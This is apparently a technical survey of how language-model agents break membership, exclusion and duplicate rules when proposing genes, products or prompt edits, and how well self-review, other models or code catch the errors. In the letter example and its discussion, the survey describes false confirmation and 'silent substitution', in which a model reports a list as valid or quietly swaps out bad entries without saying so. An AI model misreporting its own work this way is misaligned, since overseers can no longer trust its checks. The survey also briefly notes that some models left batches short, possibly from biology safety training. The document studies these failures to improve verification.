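# Checking a language-model agent's proposed list against membership and exclusion rules

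## The task, the rules and who can check them

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the replies. Researchers have used such agents to choose experiments. Suppose a biologist wants to know which human genes affect the production of an immune signal. The laboratory can run a genetic screen, in which it switches off genes one at a time, in separate cells, and measures what changes. But humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and testing all of them is expensive. So the agent proposes a list of, say, 100 genes, the laboratory tests them, and the agent uses the results to propose the next 100.

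Every gene on such a list must be one the laboratory can test, and none should be one it has already tested. These rules have little to do with biology. Language models break both, at rates that differ widely between models. The obvious remedy is to have the model check its own list before anyone acts on it. Whether that check works is a separate question from whether the model has good ideas about genes, and it is much easier to answer because a few lines of code can determine what the check should have found.

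### The proposal loop

The model's *harness* is the ordinary program around it. In each round, the harness builds a prompt from a description of the problem and the results so far. The model replies with a *batch*, the items it proposes for that round. The harness extracts the item names from the reply and passes them on for testing, which in benchmark studies means looking up the results in data from an earlier screen. The harness then adds the results to the next prompt, and the rounds continue until the budget runs out.

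Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, put this in general terms. They write $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of all candidates and $f(c)$ for the value that a test of candidate $c$ returns. Before round $i$ the agent has the history

$$Z_i = \{(c, f(c)) \mid c \in C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_{i-1}\}$$

and from it chooses the next batch $C_i$. A candidate counts as a hit if $f(c)$ exceeds some threshold, and the goal is to find as many different hits as possible over all rounds together. That goal explains the ban on repeats. If the agent has already tested a gene and it was a hit, the gene is already in the total, so proposing it again uses up a place in the batch and gains nothing. A laboratory might well want to repeat a noisy measurement, but it would plan that separately.

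The history in the prompt is therefore both evidence about where the hits are and a list of genes to leave out. Researchers disagree about how well models use the evidence. Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results among the tested genes, and on one dataset an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 78.8 hits with real results and 79.4 with shuffled ones. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.3 hits with real results and 18.4 with shuffled ones for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) still describes the question as open. Either way, a model can follow the exclusion rule without using the results, because it needs only the names of the tested genes, which shuffling leaves unchanged. Using the results well also doesn't guarantee that a model will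 avoid repeating genes.

### Four rules

Let the *allowed set* $A$ hold the items that the agent may propose, such as the genes in a screening library. Let the *tested set* $T$ hold the items already tried, and let $k$ be the number of items wanted. The model's reply is a list with $n$ entries, and the batch $B$ is the set of different items on that list. Then:

- $B \subseteq A$: every item belongs to the allowed set (the *membership rule*).
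- $B \cap T = \varnothing$: no item belongs to the tested set (the *exclusion rule*).
- $|B| = n$: no item appears twice.
- $n = k$: the list has the length that the prompt asked for.

The distinction between the list and the set matters because a set cannot hold the same item twice. Code that immediately converts the reply to a set discards any duplicates before they are counted. The four rules can be satisfied only while at least $k$ untested items remain in the allowed set, and a small library can fall below that number.

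Published benchmarks differ in what they include in $A$. Edwards and colleagues built theirs from 1,389 past screens, with ten rounds of 100 genes each, and warn that language models can invent gene names or return incomplete batches. Their main score penalises invented names and unfilled places, but not real genes that the screen did not measure. Wainrib and colleagues, also with ten rounds of 100, count any gene outside their library of about 8,000 as a violation, and note that the violations were real genes from the right gene families. The same reply could therefore pass in one study and fail in the other, so a "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which set the names had to come from.

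The tested set raises a different problem, because the harness may hold the full record while the prompt shows only part of it. *Visible but Not Avoided* (Chen, Chen and Vong, 2026) studies a loop outside biology, in which a model improves a phone-operating agent by naming one of 40 catalogued edits per round. In half of the runs, the model saw only its last eight attempts. The paper separates repeats of attempts that are still visible from repeats of those that have dropped out of view. Here, *re-proposal* means proposing an item again when the prompt shows that it was already tried. Repeating an item that the prompt no longer shows still breaks the exclusion rule, but it would be unreasonable to blame the model for that.

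### An example with letters

Suppose the allowed set is the letters A to L and the tested set is B, E and H, which leaves nine letters. The prompt asks for four new ones, and the model returns C, E, M, C.

| Entry | In the allowed set? | In the tested set? | Already on the list? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | yes | no | no | valid |
| E | yes | yes | no | breaks the exclusion rule |
| M | no | no | no | breaks the membership rule |
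| C | yes | no | yes | duplicate |

A program that only counted entries would find four and be satisfied. In fact one valid item remains, and the batch is three short.

Suppose the harness sends the list back and prompts the model to check it against the rules, a step called *self-review*. The model returns "all four are new and allowed." But E is not new, M is not allowed, and the list has only three different letters. A *false confirmation* is a review that marks a rule as satisfied when the batch breaks it. It can be worse than no review, because anyone who reads the log will see a completed check and may not look further.

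Or the model might return a corrected list, C, D, F, G, with no comment. This list obeys all four rules, which is enough if the only aim is to get four usable letters to the laboratory. But the model has replaced E, M and the second C with D, F and G without noting the change, which is called *silent substitution*. Someone who counts errors on the final list will find none, although three of the model's four original entries were bad. Any explanation the model gave for choosing E now refers to a letter that is no longer on the list. The two failures can also occur together. If the model prints "all four are new and allowed" above C, D, F, G, the statement is true of the new list but badly misleading about the old one.

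We measure a reviewer by its *detection rate*, the share of real violations it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of valid entries it wrongly flags. The false confirmation above has a detection rate of 0 out of 3. A reviewer that flagged E and M but missed the second C would score 2 out of 3, with no false alarms. We need both rates because a reviewer that rejected every entry would catch all three violations but also reject the only valid entry.

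### BioDiscoveryAgent

The best-known real case is the agent in *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Vora and colleagues, 2024), which chooses genes for laboratory screens. It chose from about 19,000 allowed genes in batches of 128. The standard experiment ran for five rounds, so the agent could test 640 genes in all. For one smaller dataset, with 1,061 genes, the batch size was 32.

Roohani and colleagues' example prompt gives the number of possible genes, 18,939, but does not name them. They explain that listing every gene is not always feasible, and that they did not want to narrow the choice arbitrarily beforehand. At the start, therefore, the model had to rely on its own knowledge of which gene names exist to follow the membership rule. The prompt had one line for the exclusion rule: "Do not include any genes from this prompt (since they're already tested)."

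By the fifth round the tested set held 512 genes, under 3% of the total. A random pick of 128 genes from the full set would include about three or four repeats. A model is likely to repeat more because it picks the genes that look most promising, which it is likely to have proposed already. When Chen and colleagues removed the history from the prompt in their own loop, the models still favoured the edits they had chosen before.

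Roohani and colleagues report that repeating tested genes was a common error and often left the agent unable to complete a selection, especially with large batches. Their harness prompted the model to select again as long as any gene in its reply was invalid. If several attempts failed, the harness added a summary of the genes still available to the prompt, covering a spread of biological pathways and functions. The program's loop controlled the retries, so they did not depend on the model noticing its own mistake.

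This account covers older models, not current ones. The first version of the agent ran on Claude v1, from 2023, and the later tests went up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The design choices have stayed in use longer than the models. *Principia* (2026), a more recent discovery system that also proposes genes, still puts earlier proposals into the prompt to reduce duplicates, and it counts its budget in distinct genes. Gupta and colleagues instead have a program choose the final items. The model names five genes as starting points, and the program fills the batch with similar genes, using an "explored" flag on each candidate to skip those it has already selected.

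Wainrib and colleagues rely much more on the model to check its own proposals. They give it full lists of the tested and untested genes, thousands of names, and instruct it to check each proposal against both lists and replace any that fail, all within the same reply. Their code also compares the replies with the library. If the model gives too few valid proposals, random genes fill the remaining places.

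### Who can do the checking

The model that wrote the batch can check it, another model can, or code can. Self-review is the easiest to set up, since it takes only another sentence in the prompt, but it may be circular. According to a notice from NIH, the US medical research agency, a language model that checks its results against its own data tends to sound more confident even when the information is false. The notice is about GeneAgent, a system that describes what groups of genes do and checks its claims against outside databases instead.

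An *external check* is one whose verdict does not come from the judgement of the model that wrote the batch. A different model meets this definition and may well not share the first model's bias toward particular genes, but it is still a language model reading two long lists, so it can miss or misread an entry. Many agents, including BioDiscoveryAgent, have a "critic" step, but the critic may be the same model under a new prompt, in which case the check is self-review and not external.

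Code is the natural external check for these four rules because they require no judgement. It looks up each name in the allowed set, in the tested set and among the earlier entries, then counts the entries. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, a paper from January 2026, describes a method that sorts the constraints in an instruction into "symbolic" ones, which Python code can check, and "neural" ones, which go to a language-model judge for a yes or no. "Every gene is in the library" is symbolic, while "Every gene is a plausible regulator of this immune signal" is neural because no set operation can check it.

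That is why the rules make a clean test of self-review. If a model approves a gene as biologically plausible, an expert might disagree, and only an experiment could decide between them, but anyone can see that a model is wrong to approve E in the letter example. When the prompt includes both lists, the model has all the information it needs, so missing knowledge can't explain an error. Scoring also takes almost no effort, so a researcher can run thousands of reviews and mark every verdict. Instruction-following research uses exact rules for the same reason. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) uses 36 deterministic checkers for rules such as "exactly 3 paragraphs", and a reply passes only if it satisfies all of its rules. That standard is harsh for a batch of 100 genes, since one repeat fails the whole list, so it makes sense to count the bad items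 as well.

The harness has to settle on one spelling per item before it compares anything, because the check is exact only if the names are consistent. Chen and colleagues could count repeats exactly because each edit in their catalogue had its own identifier. Genes often go by several names, and a program that compares spellings will treat an old alias of a tested gene as a new gene. The BioDiscoveryAgent paper also includes a version of the task in which the agent chooses from 100,576 pairs of genes. The order of the names in a pair doesn't affect the experiment, but a naive string comparison would treat the same pair in reverse order as a different one.

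## How often agents break the rules when nothing stops them

In tests published in 2026, the share of proposed items that fell outside the allowed set ranged from under 1% to about 60%. This range reflects differences in the models, the prompts, the allowed sets and how the researchers matched names. The rate of repeated items is less clear because the two main gene studies don't report it separately.

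### Genes outside the library

Wainrib and colleagues used data from Cell Painting, a technique for staining cells with dyes and measuring thousands of features in microscope images. The data cover about 8,000 genes, each switched off in turn. A gene counts as a hit if switching it off significantly changes one chosen feature, and for most features only 1–2% of genes are hits. The researchers picked ten features and ran each version of their agent ten times on each, for a total of 100 campaigns per version. Each campaign had ten rounds of 100 genes.

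One version saw the results of earlier rounds, and another, the "zero-shot" agent, did not. Both had the full lists of tested and untested genes in the prompt. To measure violations, the researchers compared the names in the model's raw replies with the library:

| Model | Out-of-library names, no results shown | Out-of-library names, results shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 45.3% |
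| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 9.1% |

The average for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't show that its violation rate rose from 0% in round one to about 60% by round six, then stayed there. Testing the agent for only one round would have suggested that it always followed the rule.

Wainrib and colleagues describe the wrong names, which are real genes such as EXOSC1, KDM3A and MED18, as a failure to follow instructions. They say the model ignores the list of untested genes and proposes genes from its own knowledge, and that it does so more often as the list shrinks.

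The first part of that explanation fits the numbers well. The library holds about 42% of human protein-coding genes, so a model that picked real genes at random without checking the list would miss about 58% of the time, which is close to the plateau. The shrinking list is a less convincing cause, because the harness had removed only 500 of 7,975 names by the start of round six. The supply of genes the model is likely to propose probably runs out much faster. Once the model has proposed every member of a gene family that the library contains, any remaining members are outside the library. The prompt for the agent that saw results may have made this worse, since it listed the most common name prefixes among the hits and told the agent to look for similar names.

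The harness did not keep rule-breaking genes out of the replies, but every agent's prompt included the self-check described earlier: "you MUST explicitly double-check your proposed genes ONE BY ONE". The 45.3% error rate is therefore for agents that had been asked to check their own lists, whether or not they did.

It is unclear how much checking the models did. The simpler agents wrote about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per campaign, or 1,400 per reply. A list of 100 gene names probably takes several hundred of those, which leaves little room to discuss strategy and then check 100 genes against two lists. But Wainrib and colleagues describe the model in one zero-shot run as verifying every gene in round one. They didn't test the agents without the instruction to check, so we can't tell from their data how many bad names it removed.

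With the same prompts, the newer model cut the violation rate to a fifth. The agent that saw results also found more hits after the upgrade, 29.3 on average instead of 21.8. Wainrib and colleagues warn against crediting the extra hits to the valid names, because the new model may also know more biology, reason better and cope better with long prompts. Their zero-shot results support the warning. The violation rate in that setting fell from 33.3% to 2.6%, but the average number of hits barely changed, from 20.1 to 20.4, even though random genes had filled the invalid places before the upgrade.

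These rates cover only the membership rule. They don't count repeats of genes already tested, because those genes are in the library. Repeats may have been rare, though. In the middle half of the Sonnet 4.5 runs, random genes filled 39–50% of the places, about the same as the share of out-of-library names. If the model had also repeated many tested genes, the harness would presumably have had more places to fill.

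### When the prompt never names the library

Edwards and colleagues tested more models, on 20 screens they had held out from training. Each screen's library covers most of the genome, between 18,000 and 22,000 genes. The prompt lists every gene tested so far, with the words "Do NOT re-suggest any of them", but it never names the library. A model can therefore follow the exclusion rule by reading the prompt, but to follow the membership rule it must know which genes exist and guess which ones the screen measured. The prompt also tells the model to return only gene symbols, so the model can't show a check in its answer.

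Their measure is the *shortfall*. If $G$ is the set of genes a model acquires over all ten rounds and $L$ is the screen's library, then

$$\text{shortfall} = \frac{|G \setminus L|}{|G|}$$

Invented names count the same as real genes that the screen did not measure. Repeats do not count under this definition because listing a name twice does not change a set.

Random selection scores 10.0%, although it cannot invent a name. The random picks come from a shared pool of 21,147 genes, and a typical test library holds about 19,000, so about a tenth of the picks fall outside it. Language models ranged from well below that figure to far above it:

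| Model | Shortfall, results shown | Shortfall, results hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.1% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.3% | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.1% | 28.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.2% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% | – |

A score below 10% is weak evidence of careful rule-following. Well-known genes are in nearly every library, so a model that picks only those will do better than chance even if it ignores the rules. A simple baseline that picks the most frequent hits from past screens has a shortfall of 1.5%.

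The high scores need more care, because they probably include places that the model left empty. The paper's other scores make it possible to check this. Its main score, the enrichment factor (EF), compares the hits a model found with the number expected from random picks. The calculation uses a count $N$ of library genes, invented names and empty places, but leaves out real genes that the screen did not measure. If FH is the fraction of the screen's hits that the model found, the definitions give

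$$\frac{N}{|L|} = \frac{\text{FH}}{\text{EF}}$$

For Kimi K2.6 this is 15.7% divided by 3.00, or 5.2% of the library, which is about 1,000 genes, the whole budget. If 54% of a full budget had been real genes outside the library, $N$ would have been nearer 460. For random selection, $N$ is about 900, as expected when a tenth of the picks are real but unmeasured. These figures are rough because they use averages over 20 screens, but the gap between 1,000 and 460 is too large for rounding to explain.

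Kimi's shortfall must therefore consist almost entirely of invented names and empty places. The same calculation gives the same result for Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. Edwards and colleagues note that Kimi and Opus often return fewer than 100 genes, possibly because of safety training on biology. Empty places therefore seem the more likely cause for those two models, although the shortfall formula leaves them out. Some of the empty places may also be repeats, if the harness drops a repeated gene and leaves its place unfilled. In any case, Haiku's 61.8% does not mean that it invented 62 names in every 100.

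Sonnet 4.6 appears in both gene studies, with 9.1% in the first and 29.7% in the second. These figures don't conflict, because the studies used different setups and measures, and neither is a general violation rate for the model. In the first study, the model was given the library and told to check, and the figure counts only names outside the library. In the second, it had neither the library nor the instruction, and the figure probably also counts names it never supplied.

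In both studies, models broke the rules more often when they could see results. This held for both Sonnet models in the first study and for all five models that Edwards and colleagues tested with and without results, though the difference was under one percentage point for Gemini and Qwen. One plausible reason is that after seeing a hit, a model tends to propose related genes, some of which are unavailable. Neither study tested this directly.

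Training on the task helped somewhat. Edwards and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on complete campaigns by GLM-5.1, partly to teach it to avoid repeats and return usable lists. Its shortfall fell from 23.4% to 19.0%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded hits and penalised batches with too few valid genes, reduced it to 16.7%, still well above GLM-5.1's 10.6%. The two published agents in the same comparison with repair built into their harness stayed below 1%.

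### Products that the shop does not stock

Recommender systems face the same membership rule, since a shop can only sell what is in its catalogue. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, gave four models a user's 30 most recent interactions and had them recommend ten items without access to the catalogue.

The share of recommendations outside the catalogue depended far more on the catalogue than on the model. It was 0.6–2.7% on MovieLens, which has 62,423 films, 11.6–38.7% on Yelp, with about 150,000 local businesses, and 49.3–61.0% on a catalogue of about 890,000 Amazon toys. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.2% on films to 50.6% on toys. Ravikumar hypothesises that models have seen film titles many times in training but have rarely seen the names of obscure toys. That would also explain why a model can do well on famous genes and badly on a specialised library.

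The prompt's wording also made a large difference. On Yelp, Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 12.9% to 1.5% when Ravikumar rewrote the prompt to tie the model's confidence ratings to the catalogue. Ravikumar intended the new wording to improve those ratings, but it also changed which businesses the model recommended.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. Exact matching recognised only about half of the items that a human annotator found in the catalogues, because models often use an alternative title. A common fuzzy-matching rule accepts too many items, because it matches a short catalogue entry to any longer title that contains all its words. In a sample of toy recommendations, this rule placed 93.8% in the catalogue, while the annotator placed 48.9% there. The violation rate for the same replies would therefore be about 6% using the rule and 51% using the annotator's matches.

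Ravikumar chose Sonnet 4.6 as the judge after comparing it with 201 human labels. It was wrong about roughly a fifth of the toys, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so it is usable for estimating an overall rate but much less reliable for deciding whether to reject a particular toy. Gene symbols are more standardised than toy names, so a gene screen should have fewer of these errors once the harness handles aliases.

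*SRBench* (2026), a benchmark for recommending a user's next item, reports much lower rates. Llama-2 and Llama-3.2 generally named non-existent items less than 0.01% of the time when they had the user's full history. With only five past interactions, Llama-3.2's rate on beauty products rose to 7.44%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3 had consistently low rates. The models and set-ups differ too much from Ravikumar's for a direct comparison, but the results show that high rates are not inevitable.

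### Items already tried

Both recommender studies measured membership only, so a film that the user had already watched would pass. For repeats, the most detailed gene data come from Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *CADS*, who tested three small open models from 2024. Each campaign had 260 places for new genes, spread over twelve rounds, and the models chose from 18,159 genes. The basic prompt showed which genes had given high and low readings, but did not tell the model to avoid them. A second prompt added a list of tested genes and a request for new ones. The table gives the average number of places that each model filled with valid new genes:

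| Model | Results shown, no exclusion list | Results shown, exclusion list added | No results, no exclusion list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.7 | 175.8 | 257.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 131.5 | 190.2 | 196.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 161.8 | 251.7 | 242.6 |

A place can go unfilled because the model repeated a name, gave an invalid one, or gave too few names. The first two columns differ only in the exclusion list and its accompanying request, so repeats probably explain most of the gap between them. Even with the list, Qwen left about a third of the places unfilled.

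In the last column, Qwen filled almost every place when the prompt contained no results, but fewer than a quarter when it did. With the readings shuffled so that they carried no information, it still filled only 55.4. Seeing gene names marked as high readings therefore seems to have been enough to make Qwen return to those genes, even without evidence in their favour.

In a separate calibration, every model filled all 40 places in the first round. As with Sonnet 4.5, the failures began in later rounds, where Qwen's median with the basic prompt was zero new valid genes, even after eight attempts.

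These are small, old models, and most of their repeats broke a rule nobody had told them. But repeats also occur in other studies. Chen and colleagues found that models in the phone-agent loop from *Visible but Not Avoided* spent 28–63% of their valid iterations on combinations they had already evaluated. *SMDD-Bench* (2026), which tests frontier models on drug design, describes agents that propose the same molecule again after it has failed a test, but doesn't report how often. The agents also keep testing variants of structures that have already broken a constraint. A lookup in the tested set would catch the repeated molecule but not the variants, because each variant is a new molecule.

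## Stating an exclusion list so that the model heeds it

A model can propose an item again even when its prompt shows that the item has failed. Three open models did this in the phone-agent loop described earlier, one of them about two times in three. Chen and colleagues, who ran that loop in October 2026, also investigated why models repeat failed items and which sentences in the prompt reduce the repetition.

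### A fixed test and a live loop

The phone agent reads screenshots and replies with a tap or an answer. It initially gets 75% of 60 test tasks right. In each of 30 iterations, the proposing model receives the catalogue of 40 edits, the agent's current configuration and accuracy, and a history of earlier attempts. It then proposes one edit, such as larger labels on the screen or an instruction to double-check answers. The program keeps the edit if accuracy rises by more than two percentage points. Either way, the program records in the history the edit, the new accuracy, whether it kept the edit, and two tasks that the agent got wrong. The program also stores every result, so retrying a rejected edit in the same configuration uses up an iteration and returns the accuracy already stored.

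Chen and colleagues ran 36 of these loops, 12 for each model. They varied the wording of the catalogue, the length of the visible history and the random seed. They also gave each model a fixed test that used a single prompt at the starting configuration, with 8 or 16 rejected edits in the history. One of those edits was the one the model was most likely to propose with no history, and the rest were random.

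| Model | Rejected edit chosen, fixed test | Rejected edit chosen, own loops | Iterations spent on known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0 of 60 | 56 of 286 (20%) | 32% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 5 of 60 | 215 of 325 (66%) | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 of 60 | 58 of 313 (19%) | 28% |

In total, the models chose a rejected edit in 5 of 180 fixed tests and in 329 of 924 loop steps, so someone who ran only the fixed test would have concluded that the prompt worked.

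The last column also includes repeats that better wording would not have prevented, because the earlier attempts had dropped out of the prompt. These repeats account for 47 of Gemma's 103 wasted iterations and 40 of Qwen's 98, but only 11 of Mistral's 226.

### Comparing the rate with chance

A 20% repeat rate sounds as if the model mostly avoids rejected edits. Whether it does depends on how much of the menu consists of rejected edits. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the observed rate with a random choice. Let $M$ be the edits the model can still add, $X$ the ones that the prompt shows as rejected for the current configuration, and $\beta$ the share of choices that fall in $X$. The *enrichment* is

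$$\alpha = \operatorname{logit}\beta - \operatorname{logit}\frac{|X|}{|M|}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The value is zero when the model picks rejected edits as often as a random choice would, positive when it picks them more often, and negative when it picks them less often.

In the paper's example, 8 of 40 edits are rejected, so a random choice picks a rejected edit with probability 0.20. If the model picks one with probability 0.35, the enrichment is −0.62 − (−1.39), or about 0.77. The odds of a repeat are then $e^{0.77}$, or about 2.2, times what they would be by chance.

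In the loops, the enrichment was +0.35 for Gemma, −0.03 for Qwen and +3.11 for Mistral. Gemma and Qwen therefore repeated rejected edits about as often as random choice would, while Mistral's odds of repeating one were about 22 times those of random choice.

The correction matters even more for genes. In BioDiscoveryAgent's fifth round, a random pick would be a repeat only 2.7% of the time, so if 10% of a model's batch were repeats, the enrichment would be about +1.4. In the 40-edit example, the same 10% would give −0.8, which means fewer repeats than chance. Repeat rates from a small catalogue and a large library are not comparable without this correction.

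### Why rejected items stay attractive

Most edits on the rejected list in the fixed test were ones the model had little reason to choose, whereas every edit on the list in the loop was there because the model had chosen it.

Chen and colleagues took situations from the loops and removed the whole history, including the scores and rejection marks. The models then chose edits that the history had marked as rejected 51% of the time, compared with 30% when the history was present. The enrichment without history was +2.72 for Gemma, +1.28 for Mistral and +2.11 for Qwen. So the models favoured these edits even when the prompt didn't mention them.

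Edits that the models had chosen earlier in other configurations showed similar enrichment, between +1.75 and +2.13. This suggests that rejecting an edit doesn't itself make a model more likely to propose it again. Instead, the edits a model is most likely to propose tend to come up first, and they remain the most likely after they fail. This comparison is post hoc and rests on only 24 to 26 situations per model, so it can't rule out a modest extra effect of rejection.

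In a gene screen, likewise, one negative result doesn't change what a model learned in training about a gene's family.

There is little sign that the models repeated proposals because they were deliberately retrying near misses. In earlier runs on the same benchmark, models repeated near misses more often than clear failures overall (9.5% against 5.5%), but within individual runs, the near-miss rate was higher in 23 and the clear-failure rate in 24. When two language models classified the reasons given in 30 repeat proposals, they found an explicit retry in only two or three. Much more often, the proposer pointed to a task that the agent had failed and suggested an edit to fix it, without considering that the edit had already been tried.

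The history lowered the repeat rate by 57 percentage points for Gemma and 36 for Qwen, but raised it by 31 for Mistral. The examples of failed tasks seem to explain part of this difference. Deleting them cut Mistral's rate by 31 points, while replacing them with an unrelated passage of similar length about the countryside cut it by only 4, so the amount of text seems to have mattered more for Mistral than its content. Qwen's rate fell by about 21 points in both cases, which suggests that the content did matter for Qwen. Gemma's rate hardly changed in either case. I do not expect a fourth model to match any of the three.

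### Which sentence helps

For the wording experiment, Chen and colleagues took 120 new situations from the loops and added one sentence just before the question. Each version of the sentence named the same edits, both those rejected and those already in use. They queried the model three times per situation.

| Sentence added | Share of replies that chose a rejected edit |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary history) | 0.30 |
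| A neutral list: these edits appear in the prompt | about 0.24 |
| A status sentence: these edits are in use or were tried and rejected | 0.09 |
| The status sentence plus "Do not propose any of them" | 0.03 |
| A sentence that opens with "DO NOT PROPOSE" and then gives the status | about 0.03 |

The researchers registered their tests in timestamped files before collecting the data, though not with an outside registry. The comparison between the status sentence and the neutral list passed, with a difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 22), and the reduction appeared in all three models. Both versions name the same edits in the same place, so the gain must come from telling the model what the names mean.

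The prohibition lowered the rate by another 5 points, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.054 after correction for testing several hypotheses at once. Almost all of the gain came from Mistral, whose rate fell by 15 points. The other two models had few repeats left to remove. Compared with the ordinary history, the "DO NOT PROPOSE" version lowered the rate by 27 points, which was statistically significant. The prohibition is still worth including because it is only six words long and may help the model that repeats most often.

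A general rule that doesn't name the excluded items reduces repeats much less. In the earlier runs, the researchers told models that results never change and that they must not propose rejected edits again. The repeat rate went from 33% (330 of 988) to 29% (292 of 997). The two experiments are not directly comparable, because one covers whole loops and the other single replies, but the difference in effect is large. BioDiscoveryAgent's instruction not to include "any genes from this prompt" is closer to a general rule, because the model has to find the names itself.

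Even with the status sentence, Mistral's enrichment stayed above chance at +0.81, compared with −1.25 for Gemma and −3.49 for Qwen.

The choice of model can matter as much as the added sentence. Qwen3-30B comes in an "instruct" version, which answers fairly directly, and a "thinking" version, which first writes out long reasoning. Given the same 40 situations and no added sentence, the thinking version repeated a rejected edit in 2 and the instruct version in 18. The gap persisted when the researchers ran both through a single provider and queried each three times: the thinking version repeated rejected edits 6% of the time and the instruct version 38%. The thinking version wrote an average of 3,896 tokens per reply, while the instruct version wrote 107. Raising the length limit alone had no detectable effect on the instruct version, so the difference lies in how the models use the extra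 length or in how their developers trained them.

These results all come from one artificial task with one set of 40 edits, in which the models named one edit at a time. None of the models was a leading commercial one. Nobody in this study tested the same sentence on the harder task of listing 100 genes drawn from thousands.

### When the record itself causes the repeat

An exclusion list could backfire if naming an item makes a model more likely to produce it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found such an effect in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models were using tools, which means that the model writes a call to a function, such as one that looks up a contact, and the program runs it. If the call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the prompt and ask the model to continue.

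Gumaan measured the probability of writing the failed call again, before and after that addition. If $a$ is the failed call, $C$ the earlier prompt and $C'$ the prompt with the failure added, the "corrective gain" is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C')$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the call. A useful error message should make $G$ positive. It was negative for all six models. The failure record multiplied the odds of each token of the failed call by about 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the failed one went from a probability of 0.06 to 0.54.

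To separate the effect of the call from that of the message, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that the program had recorded the call. The effect remained, and the call's own text accounted for 83% of it. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, but quoting the call a second time inside the message made a repeat more likely. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not change the probability of a repeat.

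These measurements used failures that the researcher had constructed. In a second experiment, one model with 0.5 billion parameters worked freely on 24 tasks:

| What the harness did after a failure | Failed calls that were exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Showed a description instead of the call | 16% | 33% |
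| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Blocked the failed call during generation | 8% | 42% |

With 24 tasks, only the last two changes in the repeat rate are clearly distinguishable from zero. Deleting the attempt did badly because the model always chose its most likely next token, so the same prompt produced the same call. Blocking worked better, but in one run the model kept the bad call and added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. The instruction did help the model solve more tasks, though Gumaan does not claim to know why.

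A prompt can still name tested items. The status sentence in the phone-agent loop named every one and cut repeats sharply, and the neutral list did no harm. Those models were at least 14 times larger than Gumaan's, and they chose a short code from a menu instead of writing out a long call. Gumaan also found that the effect weakened with size within each model family. The instruction that failed was general, like the weak one in the phone-agent runs. A harness can't replace tested genes with a description anyway, because the exclusion rule concerns particular names.

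### Do prohibitions fade?

An exclusion rule is a prohibition, and the title of Gamage's April 2026 paper, *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, suggests that models follow prohibitions less reliably than requirements as the context grows. Gamage ran 4,416 simulated conversations in which 12 models helped debug a web service. In the second turn, the model read a policy file with three formatting requirements and five formatting prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and code checked the report against each rule.

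Results for individual rules exist for only four models. Gemma 4 31B followed every rule in every conversation when the researcher added no extra tool descriptions. The table shows how often the other three complied at turn 5 and at turn 25 under the same conditions:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
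| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Never "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |

The title overstates the result. Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell sharply in two models, and compliance with the ban on code blocks fell in one. Most of the other prohibitions held. Qwen often left out the audit tag, a required action, even at turn 5. The failures seem to come more from a few rules that go against strong habits, such as using bullet points in a long technical report, than from a general weakness of prohibitions.

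The design also makes it hard to tell why a model stops following a rule. Once a model has used bullet points, they stay in the conversation, and the model may copy them. Each correct "STATUS:" also serves as an example for the next reply. Gamage acknowledges this but favours the explanation that the growing text draws the model's attention away from the policy. Across the study, the amount of text predicted failures, and the number of turns did not improve the prediction once the amount of text was accounted for. Gamage recommends restating the rules every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, but does not report testing this.

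In a proposal loop, the harness builds a new prompt each round, so it can put the exclusion rule next to the question every time and leave out the model's old replies. However, it can't stop the tested set from growing.

### Many rules at once

A gene prompt also has a membership rule, a rule against duplicates, a required length and usually a format. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (August 2026) measured the effect of adding rules by giving 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve rules each, chosen so that a valid answer always existed.

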